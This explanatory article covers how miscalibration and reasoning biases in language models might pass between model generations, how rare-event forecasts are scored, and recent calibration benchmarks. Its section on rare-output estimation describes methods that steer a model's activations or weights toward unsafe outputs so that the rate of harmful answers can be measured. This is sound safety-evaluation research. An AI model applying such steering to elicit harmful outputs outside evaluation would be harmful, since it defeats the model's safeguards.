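# How miscalibration and reasoning biases pass between generations of AI models, and whether they can be found and removed

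## What do calibration, reasoning bias and model generation mean?

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated weather service gives a 10% chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give probabilities for elections, diagnoses and whether their own answers are right. Those probabilities are often off in a consistent direction. The models also make systematic reasoning errors, some of which resemble human ones. Developers use old models to help build new ones, so both kinds of flaw could pass from one generation to the next.

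Suppose a company uses a language model to forecast whether its suppliers will fail within a year. The model gives each of 1,000 suppliers a 1% chance of failing, and 50 of them fail. The forecasts implied ten failures, so they were too low by a factor of five. An insurer who used them to price a policy paying $10,000 per failure would set aside $100 per supplier but pay out an average of $500. Now suppose the company trains a successor on the older model's answers, which include the 1% forecasts but not the true failure rate. A successor that imitates those answers perfectly will also give 1%, even if it is much better at other things.

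The suppliers are invented, but real models make errors of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events a probability below 10%, with an average of 5.4%. Seven of the 36 (19.4%) happened. The sample is small, and the test doesn't show where the error came from.

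### Calibration, overconfidence and usefulness

The formal definition closely follows the everyday one. Here *p* is the stated probability and *y* is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines a predictor as perfectly calibrated if, for every value *v* it gives, the average of *y* over the cases with *p* = *v* equals *v*.

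Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the evidence warrants. The supplier forecasts of 1% were overconfident because they implied 99% confidence that each supplier would survive, when 95% would have been right. Underconfidence is the opposite and less well-known error, such as giving 20% to events that happen 5% of the time. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) found a mild case in the betting market for Italian football, where outcomes were slightly more predictable than the odds implied.

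Overconfidence has a second sense when the probability concerns the model's own answer. It then means confidence above accuracy, such as being 90% sure but right 60% of the time. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) separates this confidence, which reflects gaps in a model's knowledge, from a forecast, which also has to reflect chance in the event itself. Confusing the two can distort a measurement, as seems to have happened in Nel's study. The prompt asked for confidence that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2-XHigh, an OpenAI model, gave 50 or more on 299 of the 300 questions. Yet its yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time, when only about 40% of the events happened. This is possible only if the model often answered "no" and then gave its confidence in that "no". It was rated the worst calibrated of the five models, but some of that error probably comes from reading its numbers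 as chances of "yes".

Calibration is a narrower virtue than it sounds. Here are three invented forecasters giving the chance of rain on the same ten days.

| Day | Rain? | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 50% | 99% | 80% |
| 2 | yes | 50% | 99% | 80% |
| 3 | yes | 50% | 99% | 80% |
| 4 | yes | 50% | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | no | 50% | 99% | 80% |
| 6 | yes | 50% | 1% | 20% |
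| 7 | no | 50% | 1% | 20% |
| 8 | no | 50% | 1% | 20% |
| 9 | no | 50% | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | no | 50% | 1% | 20% |

Forecaster A always gives the base rate, meaning the overall frequency of rain. It rained on half the days, so A is perfectly calibrated, and nobody could use A's forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. B called eight days out of ten correctly and is badly miscalibrated: rain fell on 80% of the days B put at 99%, and on 20% of the days B put at 1%. C sorts the days exactly as B does and attaches numbers that the record supports. (Ten days would prove none of this in practice. Imagine the pattern repeating for years.)

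The problem is worse with rare events, because a forecaster can look excellent by giving every outcome the same low probability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another, who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest, looks less well calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won instead of one in ten. Yet the second forecast is clearly more useful. Statisticians therefore also want forecasts to be sharp, meaning concentrated on particular outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines the aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

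Real models can behave like Forecaster B. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. After an audit, 87 valid problems remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Its stated chances were far too high, yet they were still a decent guide to which problem to try first. When a solved problem and an unsolved one were paired at random, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. A successor could therefore inherit an older model's ranking of what is likelier without inheriting its miscalibration, or the reverse, and a study that measures only accuracy could miss the miscalibration entirely.

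### Three places to read a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the ways to measure a model's confidence into three kinds. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a researcher can look up the probability the model gave to the word "Canberra", perhaps 0.85. The researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and it might write "95%". The third way is to ask the same question 20 times and count the answers. If 14 of them are "Canberra", the agreement is 70%.

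These numbers need not match. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared the confidence percentages that five small open models wrote with the models' word probabilities on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. The written percentages averaged 60 to 78 points above the models' accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their word probabilities on the same questions. On easier tests, neither measure was consistently better calibrated.

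Word probabilities are no more reliable, because they depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the surrounding prompt. An answer's average word probability was 0.149 when it followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Across 20 pairings of a model with a set of questions, the bare question made the models look underconfident in 18, and the original prompt made them look overconfident in all 20. Any claim that a new model has its predecessor's overconfidence therefore requires measuring both models in the same way, under the same prompt.

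Agreement among repeated answers can be misleading because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A written percentage is a string of tokens. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out that the "9" and the "5" in "95%" each have their own probability, as do the digits the model could have written instead. A new model that learns from an old model's text gets the "95%" but none of the probabilities behind it.

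### Cognitive bias and how researchers score it

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from sound reasoning. In anchoring, the best-known example, an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. Researchers test for anchoring with pairs of prompts. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes a pair in which the first prompt asks what level of resources the model would allocate to some purpose, and the second asks the same question after asking whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. Because the 74% carries no information, higher answers to the second prompt show anchoring.

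The score is the size of that movement. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, computes it as

*s* = *k* × (average answer with the bias-inducing prompt − average answer with the neutral prompt) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of options on the answer scale and *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means movement in the direction typical of people. Say the scale has 11 options, and the average answer rises from option 5.0 to option 6.6 once the anchor appears. The score is 1.6/10, or +0.16. Zero means that the irrelevant feature made no difference on average. Kraishan found almost exactly that figure for anchoring, +0.163 on average over seven models. For framing, where the same choice appears as either a gain or a loss, the average was −0.336. Those models were sensitive to the framing too, in the opposite direction to people.

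This score measures sensitivity to something irrelevant, but not which of the two answers was better. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define bias more strictly, as a reproducible deviation from a computable answer. In one of their examples, a model is asked whether a disease's prevalence is more or less than 80%, and then asked to estimate the prevalence. Its estimate is higher than it is after a low number in the first question. This connects bias to calibration, because an irrelevant number has led the model to give a wrong probability.

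Still, either flaw can occur without the other. The supplier model gave 1% to everything. If it would also give 1% with an anchor in the prompt, its anchoring score is zero, but its forecasts are still wrong by a factor of five. A model could also be well calibrated on neutral questions and go wrong only when the prompt contains an anchor. And some biases involve no stated probability that could be compared with a frequency. For example, escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep funding a failing project because of what one has already spent, shows up in a choice. So evidence that anchoring passes between models gives reason to suspect, but far from proves, that miscalibration does too.

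### How one model leads to the next

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and larger stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which makes highly graded answers more likely. The model stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's text alone or from its token probabilities as well.

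A model generation is one step in a line of models, each built with help from an earlier one. The earlier model can help in four ways, and each could pass that model's 1% on to the new one.

1. Weights. The new model starts from the old one's weights and trains further. Whatever in those numbers produced "1%" is still there unless the new training changes it. *Inherited Weights* (2026) calls models that share a pretrained ancestor a family.
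2. Outputs used as training data. The new model learns from text that the old one wrote, as in the opening case. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) uses the word lineage for a chain in which each model's outputs train the next.
3. Grading. The old model scores or ranks the new one's answers during training. If it prefers forecasts of 1% to forecasts of 5%, training pushes the new model towards 1%, even though the old model never wrote a forecast for it to copy.
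4. Written strategies or memories. The old model leaves notes that the new one reads while it works, such as "suppliers of this type almost never fail". The new model's weights don't change, and deleting the file removes the advice, unless answers written under its influence have meanwhile become training data.

Some of this is ordinary practice. In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models, a document that sets out how they should behave. It wrote that Claude produces many kinds of synthetic training data, including conversations and rankings of possible responses, and that all of it can be used to train future versions. Claude can therefore influence later versions through both its outputs and its grading, but this is not evidence that it passes on miscalibration in either way.

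Because developers combine these forms, it takes some care to tell which one passed on a trait. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), a study of how knowledge survives copying, compares two kinds of lineage. In one, every generation restarts from the same pretrained weights, so only text links it to the generation before. In the other, each generation also inherits its predecessor's weights. The same comparison would work for a miscalibrated forecaster.

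### Shared flaws and inherited flaws

Suppose the company tests the model's successor and finds that it, too, gives a 1% chance of failure to suppliers that fail 5% of the time. This test shows only that the two models share a flaw. The flaw might have a common cause. For example, both models may have been pretrained on business news that rarely mentions small suppliers going under, and each would have arrived at 1% alone. The successor inherited the flaw only if it gives 1% because its predecessor did, and would have given something closer to 5% with a better-calibrated predecessor. The company could check this by training a second copy of the successor on the predecessor's answers with every 1% corrected to 5%. If the copy still gives 1%, the original answers were not needed to produce the error.

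Models can share a bias without having learned it from one another. Kraishan found anchoring in all seven models, which came from four developers. Human writing is an obvious candidate for a common cause, since nearly all language models train on it and, as Huang and colleagues note, it is full of the same mental shortcuts.

Linguists and anthropologists have long had the same difficulty, which they call Galton's problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that two languages may share a feature because they descend from one ancestor, because their speakers were in contact, or because each developed it independently. If the feature came from descent or contact, counting the languages as independent cases overstates the evidence. Language models can also share flaws through descent or contact. Text from one company's model ends up on the web, and another company's model trains on it,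 so models from different companies do not necessarily have independent flaws. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may both have inherited its overconfidence. In that case, neither got it from the other, even if one came out a year later and its maker calls it the next generation.

The right fix depends on where the successor's 1% came from. If it came from the predecessor's answers, correcting those answers before training should help. If it came from the business news that both models were trained on, the successor would still give 1% even after the developer corrected everything the predecessor wrote.

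## Why are errors about rare events hard to measure?

To trace an error in a model's 1% forecast back to its predecessor, researchers first have to show that 1% is wrong. This is hard because the usual scores barely change when a small probability is wrong, and the events that would expose the error seldom happen.

### Small probabilities under the common scores

A scoring rule turns a stated probability *p* and an outcome *y* (1 or 0, as before) into a penalty. The two most common rules for yes-or-no questions are

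Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

log score = −ln *p* if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't.

Both are proper: a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by stating what it believes.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 1% and a model gives 0.1%. Its Brier penalty is about 0.998 when the event happens and 0.000001 when it doesn't, which averages out to 0.009981. A forecaster who gave the correct 1% would average 0.0099. The error therefore costs 0.000081, which is just the squared gap, (0.01 − 0.001)². Under the log score the cost is

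0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

For comparison, a model that gives 51% for a fair coin toss receives a penalty of 0.0001 under the Brier score. The Brier score therefore penalizes a tenfold error about a rare event less than a one-percentage-point error about a coin. The log score reverses that order, with a penalty about 70 times as large for the rare-event error as for the coin error.

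| True probability | Stated probability | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

The Brier score depends only on the distance between the two numbers, so it penalizes an underestimate and an overestimate equally, which an insurer wouldn't do. The log penalty is twice as large for the underestimate, which is closer to what most users of such forecasts care about. But if a model gives 0% and the event happens, the log penalty is infinite, and one such answer makes the average infinite even over thousands of good ones. A tester can replace every zero with a small floor, but then the result depends on the floor chosen. When the event happens, the penalty is 6.9 nats with a floor of 0.1% and 13.8 with a floor of 0.0001%.

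For a numerical forecast, such as tomorrow's rainfall, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*.

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the number will be *x* or less, and 1[*y* ≤ *x*] is 1 if the actual number *y* is *x* or less and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the question "will it be *x* or less?", added up over every *x*, so it is just as insensitive to the tail. If a forecast gives a 0.1% chance of rainfall exceeding each threshold from 50 to 60 mm, and the true chance is 1%, the error adds 0.00081 mm to the expected score. Giving 40% when the truth is 50%, over a single millimetre in the middle of the range, adds 0.01 mm, about twelve times as much.

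Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that CRPS rewards sharpness as well as calibration. On a set of blood glucose readings, a close relative of CRPS made a traditional statistical method look like the best calibrated of the models they tested, but a measure of calibration alone showed that it wasn't.

Expected calibration error (ECE) does measure calibration alone. The tester sorts *N* forecasts into bins by stated probability and computes

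ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |*o*ᵦ − *p*ᵦ|,

where bin *b* holds *n*ᵦ forecasts with an average stated probability of *p*ᵦ, and a share *o*ᵦ of those events happened. (If the model is rating its own answers, *o*ᵦ is the share it got right.) With the usual ten equal bins, everything below 10% lands in one bin. A model that gives 0.1% to a thousand 1% events has an expected gap of 0.009, which most readers of a results table would take for excellent calibration.

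Errors within a bin of forecasts can cancel out. Suppose a model gives 0.1% to 500 events that happen 1% of the time, and 5% to another 500 that happen 4.1% of the time. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 2.55%, so the bin's gap is zero, even though the forecasts for half the events are too low by a factor of ten. Narrower bins would separate the two groups but leave fewer events in each. Some measures don't check the tails at all. The one that Adler and colleagues prefer checks nine points of each forecast distribution, from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, so it can't detect errors in how the forecast spreads probability beyond those two points.

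### How many questions a test needs

If an event has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent questions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester needs 299 questions for a 95% chance of seeing a 1% event at least once, and 2,995 for a 0.1% event. Nel's test had 300 questions in total.

One event is weak evidence of how accurate a forecast was. For example, two forecasters might answer 300 independent questions whose true probability is 1%, with one giving 1% to all of them and the other giving 0.1%. If at most one of the events happens, which has about a one in five chance, the second forecaster gets the better average under both the Brier and the log score. It takes roughly 2,000 such questions with the Brier score, or 1,100 with the log score, for the first forecaster's true advantage in average score to reach twice its standard error.

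Estimating the frequency itself takes even more questions. If an event's true frequency is *p*, the standard error of its observed frequency over *n* questions, as a fraction of *p*, is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). Reducing this to 10% takes about 9,900 questions when the true frequency is 1% and about 100,000 when it is 0.1%.

All these numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and real questions often aren't. Suppose 300 suppliers all depend on one bank, which has a 1% chance of collapsing and causing them all to fail. Each supplier still has a 1% chance of failing, but the chance of seeing any failure in the test is 1%, compared with 95% if the suppliers were independent. In the other 99% of cases, no supplier fails, and a model that gave each one a 0.1% chance of failing would look better than a model that gave the correct 1%.

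Milder dependence between outcomes also reduces the information in a set of questions. If questions come in groups of *m* and the outcomes within a group have correlation *ρ*, then *n* questions carry about as much information about the average frequency as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With one question for each of 3,000 suppliers, in industries of 30 and with a correlation of 0.2, that is about 440 independent questions.

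Comparing forecasters only on the cases where the rare event happened doesn't work, even though it would save effort, because a forecaster who always gave the event a 100% chance would score best. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

### Tail calibration

The tail of a forecast distribution gives the probabilities of extreme outcomes, such as heavy rain or large financial losses. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate forecasts with the right tail from forecasts with the wrong one. For any such rule, a forecast can have the wrong tail and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

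A forecast can be badly wrong about extreme events and still score almost as well on average as a perfect one. For example, a perfect rainfall forecast could be mixed with a one-in-a-billion share of a second distribution that makes enormous rainfalls far more likely. For extreme enough rainfalls, nearly all of the forecast probability would then come from the second distribution. The average score would barely change, and a smaller share would change it even less.

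The theorem concerns the shape of the tail at ever higher thresholds. With enough questions about one fixed kind of event, a proper score can still distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. But according to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), two forecasts with nearly equal scores can have dissimilar tails.

Nor does it help to use several scoring rules at once, as Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, showed. They propose examining the tail separately. The tester picks a high threshold *t* and checks whether outcomes exceed it as often as the forecasts implied:

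occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above *t*) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding *t*).

A ratio of 1 is right, and a higher ratio means the forecasts were too low. The same ratio works for yes-or-no events. In the opening supplier example, it is 50/10, or 5. For a model that assigns a probability of 0.1% to events that happen 1% of the time, the ratio is 10 on average, while the ECE was 0.009.

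The other check concerns severity, meaning how far outcomes go past the threshold once they exceed it. For each such outcome *y*, the tester computes

*z* = (*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*)),

which is the fraction of the forecast's own tail that lies below the outcome. If the tail has the right shape, the values of *z* spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up near 1, outcomes keep landing at the far end of what the forecast allowed.

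The two checks can be combined using one ratio. Its numerator is the number of outcomes above *t* whose *z* is at most *u*, and its denominator is the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding *t*. A forecast is tail calibrated if, for every *u* from 0 to 1, this ratio approaches *u* as *t* rises towards the highest possible outcome.

Whether a separate check of the tail adds anything depends on how strictly one defines ordinary calibration. The strict definition, which extends the earlier one for yes-or-no events to numerical forecasts, requires that whenever a forecaster states a distribution, outcomes follow it. A forecaster who meets that definition also gets the tail right. The routine test is weaker because it pools all the forecasts and checks, for example, that a tenth of outcomes fall below the forecasts' 10% quantiles. A forecaster who aims too high half the time and too low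 the other half can pass this test because the errors cancel overall, even though they may not cancel in the tail.

Allen and colleagues found this in real weather forecasts. They compared several ways of turning a weather model's output into probabilities, using 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 European stations. The raw output was 51 simulated values, which gives a probability of zero to any amount above the highest. Two statistical corrections, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a distribution designed for extremes, did much better overall. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, but its tail was clearly too thin, so anyone choosing by CRPS would have picked the forecast that was worse at predicting heavy rain.

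At the 15 mm threshold, which covers roughly the wettest 0.5% of readings, the winner comfortably passed the severity test but narrowly failed the occurrence test, with a p-value of 0.04. These tests assume that readings are independent, but one storm can soak dozens of stations on the same day, so the p-values are probably too small.

This is direct evidence about miscalibration, but in weather forecasting. Running the same checks on a language model would take thousands of numerical questions for which the model gave a whole distribution. (*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) goes further and adds tail miscalibration to the training score.)

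### Rare outputs are a different quantity

Several recent papers estimate tail probabilities for language models, meaning the chance that a model produces a rare output. These estimates are not evidence about calibration, which is how well a model's forecasts match what happens. Suppose a model is asked how likely a supplier is to fail, and it answers "1%" in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and "90%" in the remaining run. The 1% is a forecast about the supplier, but the papers would estimate the one-in-10,000 chance that the model answers "90%", which is the same whether or not the supplier fails.

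Rare outputs are much easier to study than rare events in the world, because a researcher can rerun the model at will and can compute the probability of any particular text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Plain sampling is still impractical for the rarest outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring an output with probability 10⁻⁹ to within a 10% relative standard error takes about 10¹¹ runs, which follows from the same formula used for the supplier questions.

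The standard remedy is importance sampling. The researcher samples from an altered model that produces the rare output often, then corrects for the alteration:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ [*p*(*yᵢ*)/*q*(*yᵢ*)] × *h*(*yᵢ*).

Each *yᵢ* is an output of the altered model, *q* is its probability under that model, *p* is its probability under the original, and *h* is 1 if the output is of the rare kind and 0 if not. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the altered one does so in half its runs, with the same mix of wordings. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 runs of the altered model, about 250 answers are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. 500 runs of the original model would probably have produced no harmful answers. But this method requires *p*, which is unknown for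 real-world events such as a supplier's failure.

The estimate also goes wrong if the altered model rarely produces part of the event. Suppose the harmful answer comes in two versions, each with probability 0.00005. The altered model gives the first in half its runs and the second once in a million. Almost every set of 500 runs will miss the second version and give an estimate of about half the true probability. If the second version does appear, its weight of 50 pushes the estimate to about a thousand times the true probability. The error is hard to detect in the usual sample because all the weights in it look steady.

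The 2026 methods differ mainly in how they reach the rare outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues push the model's internal activations in an unsafe direction (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026), and Yang and colleagues adjust the model's weights. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues repeatedly rewrite the end of a text, favouring rewrites that bring it closer to the rare kind of output (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026). Liu, Didier and colleagues use only the original model (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). They copy promising half-finished answers and divide each answer's probability weight among its copies.

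| Method | Rarity | Gain over plain sampling | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | about 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | 10,000 plain samples per question |
| Liu and colleagues | about 10⁻⁵ | about 2 times, in the best settings | about a million plain samples |
| Dorman and colleagues | orders of magnitude beyond plain sampling | no single figure | 4.2 million plain samples, which don't reach the far tail |
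| Yang and colleagues | down to 10⁻⁹ | over 800 times on average, below 10⁻⁷ | probabilities computed from the model's next-token probabilities |

At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left questions with no harmful answers out of the comparison. The reference value in Liu and colleagues' main comparison, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, comes from just 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576. Its standard error is about 28%, so although their best estimates came within 5% of it, they may not be that accurate. Dorman and colleagues say that their far-tail figures are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

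Yang and colleagues have the most reliable check on their estimates. Many of the events they study are the appearance of a chosen token in the output. Each ordinary run gives the probability of that token at every step, whether or not it appears, and adding these up gives reference values with standard errors of around 1% even for the rarest events. The test is less realistic, though, because these events only stand in for real failures and the models were small (the larger had 2.6 billion parameters). The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each, 95% of those for the smaller model's rarest events fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference value.

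Researchers then have to score these estimates, and the trouble with Brier and log scores comes back. Squared error hardly notices an estimate of zero, and the main alternatives are infinite or undefined there. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a compromise. For a true probability *T* and an estimate *E*, the penalty is

∫ (*x* − *T*)/(*x* + *ε*)^*α* d*x*, from *T* to *E*.

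The small constant *ε* keeps the penalty finite at zero, and *α* sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At *α* = 1.5, the penalty is about the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high. At *α* = 2 and with a negligible *ε*, the penalty is 6.7 for estimating 0.1% when the truth is 1%, and 1.4 for estimating 1% when the truth is 0.1%.

Parulekar and Liu tested their estimation method on a task from Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The task is to estimate how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice. The reference values came from running very small models on about 4.3 billion inputs, and even in a sample that large, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ would be expected only about four times. Parulekar and Liu's method did at least as well as the alternatives when the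 scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, an older method from Wu and Hilton did better because it tends to overestimate.

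## How well calibrated are current models, and do newer ones do better?

Current language models are overconfident on some kinds of questions and underconfident on others, and a newer version is not reliably better calibrated than the one before it. On numerical forecasts with extreme outcomes, more capable models have sometimes done worse than weaker ones.

### The latest figures

The most recent figures are from the November 2026 study by Khaitan and colleagues, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved far fewer open problems than it predicted. It was overconfident at every confidence level. It solved two of the 42 problems to which it assigned a 50–59% chance of success, and three of the eight to which it assigned 80–89%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by assigning 50% to every problem. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a plausible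 reduction to a simpler problem as nearly a proof. However, the model chose the problems itself. If its estimates were noisy, this favoured problems on which it was too optimistic, so its overconfidence might well be smaller on problems that someone else picked.

A month earlier, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reported the opposite error. Frontier models read evidence about scientific hypotheses, half of which turned out to be supported, and gave probabilities that were too low on average. Telling them to start from 50% helped somewhat. The paper calls the low probabilities underconfidence, but they can also be overconfident, as the supplier forecasts were.

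*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models' confidence in their own answers to 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some were spatial puzzles or arithmetic, some asked for an exact word from a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best (lowest) Brier score among the models, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the average score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

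Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, meaning it was right more often than its stated probabilities implied. This is clearer evidence of caution than the result on scientific hypotheses, because here the model gave the probability that its own answer was right.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent overconfidence or underconfidence in models' football forecasts. But it averaged the probabilities of seven model versions before comparing them with the results, so one version's overconfidence could have cancelled out another's underconfidence.

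Models look much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, computes a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. It uses the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists these figures from February 2026:

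| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 |

The models with higher accuracy mostly have smaller calibration errors, but their average confidence may be just as high. A model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than its root-mean-square calibration error, so average confidence could be up to 89% for Llama and up to 96% for Gemini. If both were close to those limits, Gemini's smaller error would be due entirely to its higher accuracy.

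The exam may account for some of the error. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one is marked wrong and looks overconfident.

### New versions on the same questions

Finding out whether an upgrade helps requires giving both versions the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) did this with 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The models saw only the question, without news or a market price. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" for every question would have scored 0.216.

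Neither Claude upgrade improved the score. It worsened by 0.004 from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, which could easily be chance, and by 0.009 from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, which was statistically significant but small. The headline comparison also doesn't adjust for an advantage Sonnet 4.6 had: its training data ran to January 2026 and could have included the outcomes of 480 of the 1,152 questions on which Li and colleagues compared the two Sonnets.

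These comparisons measure calibration together with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. When Li and colleagues split the Opus score into its parts, miscalibration made up only 0.012 of the total of 0.193, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between stated probability and observed frequency. Most of the score reflects uncertainty about the events themselves, so calibration could have changed noticeably between versions without changing the total much.

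Nel's KalshiBench test of December 2025 compared models from different companies. Its safest result is the gap between each model's average confidence in its own answer and its accuracy. This gap is the same whether the number a model gave was its confidence in "yes", as the prompt asked, or in the answer it had given.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
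| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were overconfident. Even Opus 4.5, which had the smallest gap, did poorly at the extremes. Events it gave less than a 10% chance happened more often than it predicted, and only 14 of the 20 events to which it gave an average probability of 94.6% happened.

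Nel also concluded that extended reasoning harms calibration, mainly because GPT-5.2-XHigh had the worst ECE. That figure is doubtful because the confidence the model reported seems to refer to the wrong thing. In a cleaner comparison, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The lowest level had the worst Brier score, 0.141, compared with 0.117 for the standard level and 0.121 for the highest.

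Release date did not reliably predict calibration in this test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, scored 0.367, the worst of the 15 models, which included the older Gemini 2.5 models. But Flash-Lite is the smaller model of its generation, and the larger model in each generation scored better.

An upgrade can also change how readily a model answers. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

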